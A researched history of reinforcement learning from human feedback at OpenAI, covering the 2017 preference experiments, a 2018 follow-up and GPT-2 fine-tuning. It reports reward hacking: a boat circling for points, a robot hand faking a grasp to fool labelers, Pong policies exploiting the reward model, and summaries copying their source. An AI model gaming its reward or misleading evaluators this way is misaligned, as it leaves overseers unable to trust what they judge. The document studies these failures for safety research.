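# Reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, from the 2017 preference experiments to InstructGPT

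## What learning from human feedback is, and the problem it was meant to solve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare two or more of the system's outputs, such as short clips of it playing a video game or answers to a question, and choose the best one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. They then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

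Learning from human feedback became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. By then OpenAI researchers had been publishing on the method for more than five years, at first with colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Many of them took it up because they worried about the safety of future AI, especially about what happens when a capable system pursues a goal that its designers got slightly wrong.

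### Rewards, and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns one point if the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. The points are the reward, and the rule that turns a temperature into a choice is the policy. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the training algorithm shifts the policy toward choices that earned more points, until it reaches a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

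The reward is the thermostat's only instruction, which is enough because people want a certain temperature and an instrument can measure it. Games work too, because they come with a score, but most useful work does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that began OpenAI's work on RLHF, gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would need to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function. A designer can write one that is roughly right, but training will then optimize it, including the parts that are wrong.

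OpenAI ran into this problem in 2016 with the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in the OpenAI post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players are meant to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route and get no direct credit for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that score and racing would go together, so they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained policy found an isolated lagoon, where it steered the boat in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the policy scored 20 percent more on average than human players, without having to finish the course.

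The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the researchers had given it a flawed measure, by which circling the lagoon was the better policy. Clark and Amodei listed some possible remedies. The policy could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or it could train on many similar games in the hope of picking up a common-sense idea of what a race is for. They also suggested letting people evaluate the agent's attempts, and thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

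### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Six months before the boat post, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had treated failures of this kind as a general research problem. It discussed accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behavior that arises from poor design. Amodei, one of its two lead authors, was then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) credits Google Brain researchers with leading the work. Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, and John Schulman, at OpenAI, were also authors. Christiano was later the first author of the 2017 preferences paper, and Schulman was the lead author of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI went on to use with language models.

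The paper sets out five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example. Two of them, exploring safely and coping with unfamiliar surroundings, concern the learning process. The other three concern the objective, and these are the ones relevant to RLHF.

One problem is side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else in the room that should not be broken.

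Another is reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, as the boat did. If the cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. A designer might notice that a good day's cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, but the robot can then pour the bottle down the drain. Economists call this last problem Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks what you want stops tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. Amodei and colleagues thought such cases had common causes, such as the fact that a designer can usually measure only part of what matters, and were not just individual designers' mistakes. They expected the problem to get worse as agents and their surroundings became more complex.

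The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when people can recognize good work but checking it takes too long. The real objective for the cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. No one can do that for every training attempt, so training has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. One of the paper's suggestions was to train a model on the few cases where someone has supplied the reward, then use its predictions everywhere else. The paper also proposed a toy test in which an agent learns Atari games from a small number of direct reward signals. The 2017 project came close to carrying out that proposal, with human comparisons as the signal.

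They also saw that a learned reward is a model with errors in it, and that if it scores some odd behavior far too highly, a policy may well find that behavior. This problem later became known as overoptimization, and every project that uses a reward model has had to guard against it.

### Replacing the written reward with people's judgments

People can make mistakes when they write a reward function, so one response is to stop writing it. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences*, which accompanied the paper of the same year, gave the aim as removing the "need for humans to write goal functions".

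One option is for people to demonstrate a task and have the policy copy them, but this doesn't work when they can't do the task themselves. Few people could show a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body how to move, for example. People can also watch each attempt and assign the reward themselves, but reinforcement learning with large neural networks can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge a small sample of the behavior, fitted a reward model to those judgments, and used the model to score the rest. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

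Learning from human feedback assumes that recognizing good behavior is easier than producing or defining it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey mostly about the method's flaws, names this as the method's main advantage when it works well. But if the people comparing outputs are careless, or an output fools them, the reward model learns to reward the outputs they wrongly preferred.

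Researchers were already studying how to learn from human ratings and comparisons before 2017. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of such work, including Knox and Stone's TAMER, which fitted a reward model to a human trainer's feedback, and papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2011 to 2014, two of which use the same basic approach as the 2017 paper. The contribution Christiano and colleagues claimed was scaling this approach up to deep neural networks and much more complex behavior.

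### From games to language models

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It writes by adding a predicted token to the text and repeating. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which engineers train the model to make these predictions on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020.

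A base model has learned a great deal, but continuing a text is different from answering a question. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and later moved to OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how such a text would continue on a random webpage.

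Language models have a problem like the boat's. They are trained to predict the next token, which is easy to measure but only partly overlaps with being useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls the prediction objective "misaligned" for this reason. Alignment here means getting a model to act as its user intends. Other researchers use the word for the larger task of preventing catastrophe from powerful AI, and both senses appear throughout the history of RLHF.

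The remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. OpenAI's language projects converged on a three-stage method, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as follows.

1. Labelers, people whom the company pays to write or compare outputs, write good answers to a set of prompts. Engineers train the base model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but only on examples of the behavior they want.
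2. The model produces several answers to each of many prompts, and labelers rank them. Engineers train a reward model on the rankings. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that labelers would be likelier to prefer.
3. The model from the first stage becomes the policy. It answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the policy toward answers that score well. Labelers play no part here, which is why the policy can practice on far more answers than anyone could read.

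The last two stages can repeat, with labelers comparing answers from the newest policy. In the third stage, OpenAI also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, which makes the policy less likely to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

The setup is simpler than the thermostat's in some respects. The policy can already write at the start, the whole answer counts as one action and earns one reward, and the next prompt does not depend on that answer. A demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer, token by token, while a comparison of two complete answers teaches it what to avoid as well as what to prefer. Lambert describes the three stages as the standard recipe around the time of ChatGPT's release. Companies now use RLHF as one part of a longer sequence called post-training.

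### When people cannot judge the work

Learning from human feedback assumes that the person comparing two outputs can tell which is better. In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* described that assumption as a fundamental limitation of the method. Its examples were finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and it warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published three proposals for tasks that are hard for people to evaluate, and these come up repeatedly in the later papers.

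*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current AI system, and combines the replies into an answer. The system then trains on these answers, and the process repeats with the improved system.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, for instance, the other can point out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time.

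The DeepMind paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced recursive reward modeling. In this method, engineers use human feedback to train assistants on narrow checking tasks, and these assistants then help people judge a more capable system. For example, a user training a system to write fantasy novels could have assistants summarize the plot and check the grammar, so that the user doesn't have to read every draft in full.

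Each proposal depends on an assumption that could be false. Amplification assumes that hard questions can be broken into easier ones. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Recursive reward modeling assumes that judging a task's result is easier than doing the task, and Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next system. The 2018 papers could not settle these questions. The amplification experiments used toy puzzles with a hand-coded program in place of the person, the debate experiment used images of handwritten digits with a small classifier as judge, and Leike and colleagues presented a research plan.

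Like plain RLHF, the proposals also have to learn from feedback that is expensive to collect. Christiano later wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that this was why nothing more elaborate was possible until the basic method worked.

### The projects in order

- June 2017: Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, published their work on Atari games and simulated robots.
- September 2019: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.
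- September 2020: Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, turned to summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI followed with summaries of whole books in September 2021.
- December 2021: OpenAI published WebGPT, which answers questions with the help of a web browser.
- January 2022: InstructGPT became the default model in OpenAI's service for software developers, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).
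- March to September 2022: DeepMind published GopherCite and then Sparrow. In between, Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff had founded, described its own RLHF-trained assistant.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.

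## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on training neural networks from human comparisons alone. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on it at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. They wanted to know whether people without technical training could teach a policy a complex task by comparing short clips of its behavior, and do so in few enough hours to be practical.

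The researchers deliberately used mostly tasks that already had a score, so they could hide the score from the policy during training and use it afterward to measure how well the policy had learned. They also ran every task with a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had considered starting with only simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to go straight to real people.

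### Three processes at once

The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs three processes in parallel.

1. The policy acts. In an Atari game it sees the screen and chooses a move. The reward model gives each step a number, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. People compare. Software takes pairs of clips from the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and shows them side by side. A person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
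3. Engineers' code refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

People judge clips of the policy's behavior, their answers are used to update the reward model, and the updated model resumes scoring the policy. Because the reward changes while the policy learns, the researchers chose algorithms that tolerate such changes, A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots. Both adjust the policy directly in small steps.

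The policy acted more or less at random at first, so the first clips showed very little. The Atari runs began with 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's behavior, and the robot runs collected a quarter of all their comparisons at this stage. The rate of requests for comparisons then fell gradually. The early comparisons gave the reward model a reasonable start, and the later ones covered situations that the policy reached only once it had some skill.

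The contractors who gave most of the feedback received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds on an average comparison. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. They were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the player had reached its current situation, so having more lives left didn't count. For a simulated robot called Hopper, they judged clips first by the movement of its center to the right and, in a tie, by the center's height.

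The researchers also had to remove hints about the goal from the tasks. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which is a hint that falling is bad. They removed these endings so that the policy had to learn this from the feedback.

### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison shows which clip a person preferred, but not how strongly or which moment in the clip was responsible. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every step. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to learn these rewards from the comparisons. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons.

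Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for every step of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and P₂, the probability for clip 2, is 1 − P₁. If the summed rewards are 2 and 1, then P₁ is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. If the sums are equal, it is 50 percent. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 also give 73 percent. Chess ratings work in the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

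The reward model is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that these predictions fit the answers people gave. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, added up over all comparisons:

loss = − Σ (μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person called a tie, both are one half, and the loss is lowest when the two sums are equal. In the example above, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose clip 1, as the model expected, and 1.31 if the person chose clip 2. Training lowers the loss by raising the predicted rewards in clips that people chose and lowering them in clips they rejected. A single comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip led the person to choose it, but over thousands of comparisons, the moments that appear repeatedly in chosen clips get higher predicted rewards.

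People also press the wrong key, and the formula doesn't allow for that. If the reward model is almost certain that one clip is better, a single mistaken answer adds a very large amount to the loss, and training will distort the model to accommodate it. The researchers therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used the same correction in a 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and wrote it as 0.9 × P + 0.05. This lowers the 73 percent in the example to about 71 percent. It also keeps every prediction at or above 5 percent, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

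The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every step's reward would not change how well the rewards fit the comparisons. The system rescales the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the policy.

The researchers usually trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled outputs. To choose which pairs people would compare, the software drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most.

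### Results on tasks with a hidden score

The first group consisted of eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged "ant" run or an arm touch a target. With 700 human comparisons per task, policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although training on a learned reward was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective, depending on the task. On the ant, human feedback did clearly better than the simulated judge. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be more useful for training than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

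With 1,400 simulated comparisons, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward may be better "shaped", meaning that it gives credit for steps that usually lead to success as well as for success itself. Such a reward can help a policy learn faster by giving it useful feedback earlier.

The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each game, and the results varied a lot:

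- On BeamRider and Pong, as few as 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the real score.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, simulated comparisons got there eventually, but more slowly.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never caught up, though the policies improved substantially.
- Human comparisons generally did as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated ones. The researchers suspected labeling errors, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace at which contractors worked.
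- On Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- On Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons beat the A3C algorithm trained on the real score.

In Enduro, the player scores by overtaking cars, and a policy that steers at random hardly ever overtakes one, so the real score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress toward passing a car. This is an advantage of human feedback, but A3C was a weak baseline on Enduro, and DQN, another standard algorithm, reached similar results from the real score. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the Enduro performance as superhuman. They were also blunter than the paper about the failures, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout.

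All human-feedback results come from one training run per task, while the curves for simulated feedback and the true reward are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. A difference between human and simulated feedback on any one task could therefore be luck. The Hopper curve is irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. On two of the eight robot tasks, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback because time was short.

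Matthew Rahtz, a programmer with no part in the original work, rebuilt the system as a side project and found that luck could strongly affect the results. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes a very simple test task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, in which settings that had worked the first time succeeded in only one of three repeat runs. The project took eight months instead of the planned three, and about $850 of rented computing. The rebuilt system eventually worked, and Rahtz's notes on the code list a policy that learned Pong from simulated comparisons and one that learned from human comparisons to drive alongside other cars in Enduro. Rahtz used a single reward model, randomly chosen clips and no correction for random answers, so several of the original refinements were not essential for these tasks.

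### Behaviors that have no score

Games with a hidden score could show that the method worked, but it was meant for tasks that nobody has written a score for, and the researchers tried three of these. The one-legged robot Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In Enduro, a policy learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background scenery confused it. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and could judge the results only by watching.

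OpenAI's announcement compares the backflipping robot, which learned from human feedback, with one that learned to flip from a hand-written reward. The reward multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that depended mainly on its height, with small adjustments for how it moved. It took two hours to write and produced a backflip that worked but was much less elegant. The policy trained with human feedback gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the person judging it spent less than one hour.

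The same announcement described a case in which the method rewarded the wrong behavior. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy learned to place the hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people comparing clips could not judge depth and preferred the clips that looked right, and the reward model accurately learned this mistaken preference. The problem was easy to fix because the researchers could see what had gone wrong. They drew thick white lines in the scene to make distances visible.

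### Why the feedback had to continue

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using simulated comparisons, to find out which ones mattered. In the most informative test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so every one was a comparison of the untrained policy's behavior.

In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, playing extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had learned only part of what makes good play from the early clips, and the improving policy reached situations unlike those clips. Leike, Martic and Legg explained that the reward model can overestimate rewards in such situations, and the policy then learns the overrated behavior. The volleys were an early case of overoptimization. People who keep comparing new clips can see the volleys and mark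 them down, and the researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

The other tests had more mixed results. Asking people about the clips on which the reward models disagreed most was meant to save effort, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random. Comparisons worked better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the true reward varies widely and is hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the system used only the sign of the score, neither was consistently better.

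On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much less from a comparison of two single frames than from a comparison of two clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People also needed a moment to understand any clip, however short. The researchers therefore used clips of one to two seconds, roughly the shortest length at which that moment no longer took up most of the comparison time.

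### Cost, and what was new

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps. People made 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, so they saw 275,000 steps, or about half of one percent of what the policy did. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of a day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor at about $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

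Christiano and colleagues concluded from this that using even less feedback would gain little, because computing already cost about as much as the labor. The estimate leaves out the failed runs, the contractors' five minutes of practice and the researchers' own time, and Rahtz's $850 gives some idea of how much experimenting can add. Still, the estimate shows that the human feedback for a finished run had become affordable. They left it out of the version they published at NeurIPS.

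Christiano and colleagues named Riad Akrour and colleagues' work as the closest to theirs among earlier work on learning from comparisons. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where a designer knows what the swarm should do but not what reward each robot should get. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and proposes another policy. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses in a simulated cancer treatment.

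Akrour and colleagues asked an expert to judge whole demonstrations and modeled the expert's preferences as a weighted sum of features. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips and modeled their preferences with a deep neural network that worked directly from the screen or the robot's sensors. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

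Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already proposed comparing short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), arguing that people find them easy to judge. But their expert was a program that compared each clip with the behavior of a known target policy. Both clips also had to start from the same situation, so the method needed a simulator that could be reset at will. In the 2017 work, people compared the clips, which usually started from different situations and were therefore harder to compare. TAMER, an earlier system by Knox and Stone, also used people, who rated the agent's behavior as they watched it, but it was suited to tasks that a policy can learn far more quickly than an Atari game.

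Scaling up the approach required some new engineering, such as running the three processes in parallel and averaging several reward models. OpenAI soon released RL-Teacher for others to use (*Gathering human feedback*, 2017). The package had under 1,000 lines of code and included a reward model, a web page for comparing clips, and reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO.

### Adding demonstrations, 2018

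Comparisons had two weaknesses that the 2017 experiments only partly exposed. If a policy never happens to do anything interesting, people have nothing useful to compare. Each comparison also conveys at most one bit, so a person can supply only a few hundred bits an hour. Ibarz and three colleagues at DeepMind, working with Geoffrey Irving and Amodei at OpenAI, tried to fix both problems by starting from examples of a person playing.

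Follow-up experiments used nine Atari games, six of them from the 2017 set. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are difficult because a player must explore for a long time before scoring. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and the policy first learned to imitate these recordings. It then went through the same cycle as before, with up to 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of human time. In some runs the system also created comparisons automatically by pairing a clip of the expert with a clip of the early policy and marking the expert's as better. The policy learned through a version of DQN adapted to demonstrations.

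Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. On Pong and Enduro, the policies did better than the expert, which imitation alone cannot achieve. Ibarz and colleagues called this superhuman, but the expert was a modest standard. The expert's average score at Pong was −8, or eight points behind the opponent, while the trained policies reached about 19.

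Most of these results used the simulated judge. Training on real contractors' answers worked better than training on the simulated judge's in only one game, BeamRider, and clearly worse in three. Some of the gap came from mistakes, which the researchers put at 5 to 10 percent of answers. The rest came from contractors wanting something other than a high game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

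Sometimes the simulated judge itself was flawed. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air. The policy never learned to do this because the researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and it could gain more than it lost by staying underwater and shooting until the air ran out.

Ibarz and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the Pong test. They froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original on any game, even though the reward model had already been trained on comparisons from an entire successful run. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse. It found behaviors that the model overrated, so the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed.

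When people kept comparing clips during training, the researchers found no persistent cases of the policy exploiting the reward model. The score sometimes dipped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong. Once the policy used a loophole often enough for it to appear in the clips, people could prefer clips without it, and the next refit of the reward model closed the loophole.

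## Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human choices, 2018–2019

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language as soon as the first experiments worked. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who later led the work on GPT-1. The prototype used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time and keeps what it needs in a fixed-size memory. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, can look back at all the earlier text when it predicts a token. Christiano did not find the LSTM results promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and an early version of amplification by the end of that year, but later said that both estimates were about two and a half times too optimistic.

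Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the time of the prototype and was more convinced than Christiano that language was the domain to study. He planned to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to write much of its own language-model software while colleagues were still building GPT-2. Irving led OpenAI's Reflection team before moving to DeepMind, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024). *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), his slides for an April 2019 talk, shows Reflection as one of four safety teams and puts natural language among the company's capabilities work.

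The team published its first results in September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues argued that people express complex values in language, and that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all need people and AI systems to communicate. Another reason they gave for the work was that supervised fine-tuning alone does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes its own text.

### Four continuations and one choice

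The researchers started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They set up every task as a text for the model to continue. To get a summary, for example, they gave it a Reddit post followed by "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") and used what it wrote next as the summary.

Labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read a prompt with four continuations and picked the best. Showing four options instead of two let them judge more text for each prompt they read. The team trained the reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula from the 2017 work, extended from two options to four. They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but even good labelers used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the policy changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

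Judging text requires understanding language, so the researchers built the reward model from a copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They rescaled this number so that text from the original GPT-2 had an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also tried using one network as both policy and reward model, hoping that this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation. This failed because the policy trained on two million continuations, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Training the reward model at the same pace required repeating the labels so many times that it overfitted them.

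### How PPO changes the policy

PPO uses the reward model's scores to update the policy. The policy generates continuations for a batch of prompts (512 or 1,024 in this project), and the reward model scores each continuation. PPO also keeps a running estimate of the expected score. It makes choices more likely if they led to a better score than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one.

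Producing text is slow, so PPO uses each batch several times (four times here). The policy changes with each pass, and if it changes a lot, scores for text the earlier policy wrote are a poor guide to what it would write now. PPO therefore compares the current probability of each token with its probability when the text was written. Once that ratio has moved by a set amount, usually 20 percent, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves PPO's objective. This limit is meant to keep the new policy close to the old one, which is why the method is called "proximal".

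That limit applies to one batch, and two million continuations make up thousands of batches. Many small steps can still take the policy a long way from where it started. The KL penalty limits the total distance. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory. The policy is trained on

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the policy gives to writing it, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives to writing exactly the same words. The number β sets how much the difference matters.

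Suppose a summary scores r = 1.5 and the logarithm is 20. The policy is then e²⁰, or almost 500 million, times as likely as the original GPT-2 to write that summary. The ratio multiplies from token to token, so in a 75-token summary the policy needs to give each token only about 30 percent more probability on average than the original did.

- With β = 0.03, the setting for Reddit posts, the penalty is 0.6 and R is 0.9.
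- With β = 0.1, the setting for news articles, the penalty is 2.0 and R is −0.5.

A typical continuation from the original model has a score near 0 and almost no penalty, so its R is about 0. The policy therefore gains by moving toward this summary under the smaller β, but would do better to stay unchanged under the larger one. The KL divergence, for which the penalty is named, is the average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes.

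The formula also has an exact best solution. The ideal policy multiplies the probability that the original model gives each text by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, every extra 0.1 of reward makes a text about 2.7 times more likely relative to other texts. Because the original probability remains a factor, nonsense that the original model would almost never write needs a very high reward to become common.

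To measure how close training came to this ideal, the researchers needed a reward they knew exactly. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used it in place of the human labelers. After two million continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the best possible for its distance from the original model, though longer training closed most of the gap. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices was enough to do nearly as well as training directly on the classifier.

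The researchers also ran the classifier task without the penalty, with only a bonus for varied output. One continuation of a romantic passage began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The words are cheerful, which is all the classifier measured. In the style tasks, labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

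β was hard to set because two runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the original model. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β automatically. At each step, β rose by up to 2 percent if the policy was farther from the original model than the target, and fell if it was closer.

### Cheerful and descriptive fiction

In the easier tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book in a given style, one or two dozen tokens at a time. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation for one model and the most vividly descriptive for another.

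Five thousand human choices were enough to tune GPT-2 for either positive sentiment or description. On 1,024 new passages, the majority of three labelers preferred the tuned model to the original 88 percent of the time for sentiment and 86 percent for description. Models trained on 20,000 choices were hardly better. On 77 percent of passages, the sentiment model also beat one trained on the Amazon review classifier, so human choices about the task itself worked better than scores from a classifier built for a related task.

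In one passage, three villagers walk up to the counter of a police station. The original GPT-2 continues with lines such as "Hello, can I help you?" In all three printed samples from the tuned model, somebody smiles, and in one the constable's eyes also twinkle. The model had learned a fairly shallow form of what labelers were asked to reward. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out a related limit of the percentages. The evaluation used labelers from the same company that had supplied the training choices, so it shows that the policy fitted their judgments but not that those judgments were good.

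### Summaries that copied

The problem with the summarization experiments was the human judgments. The team used Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and collected 60,000 labels for each of the main models. The table shows the share of 1,024 texts for which at least two of three labelers preferred the resulting model's summary to an alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
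|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries, then on 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A 774-million-parameter model apparently beat human-written summaries almost every time but lost to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source. Ziegler and colleagues called the first result "worrisome". They found that the model had copied 71 percent of its sentences from the source for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles.

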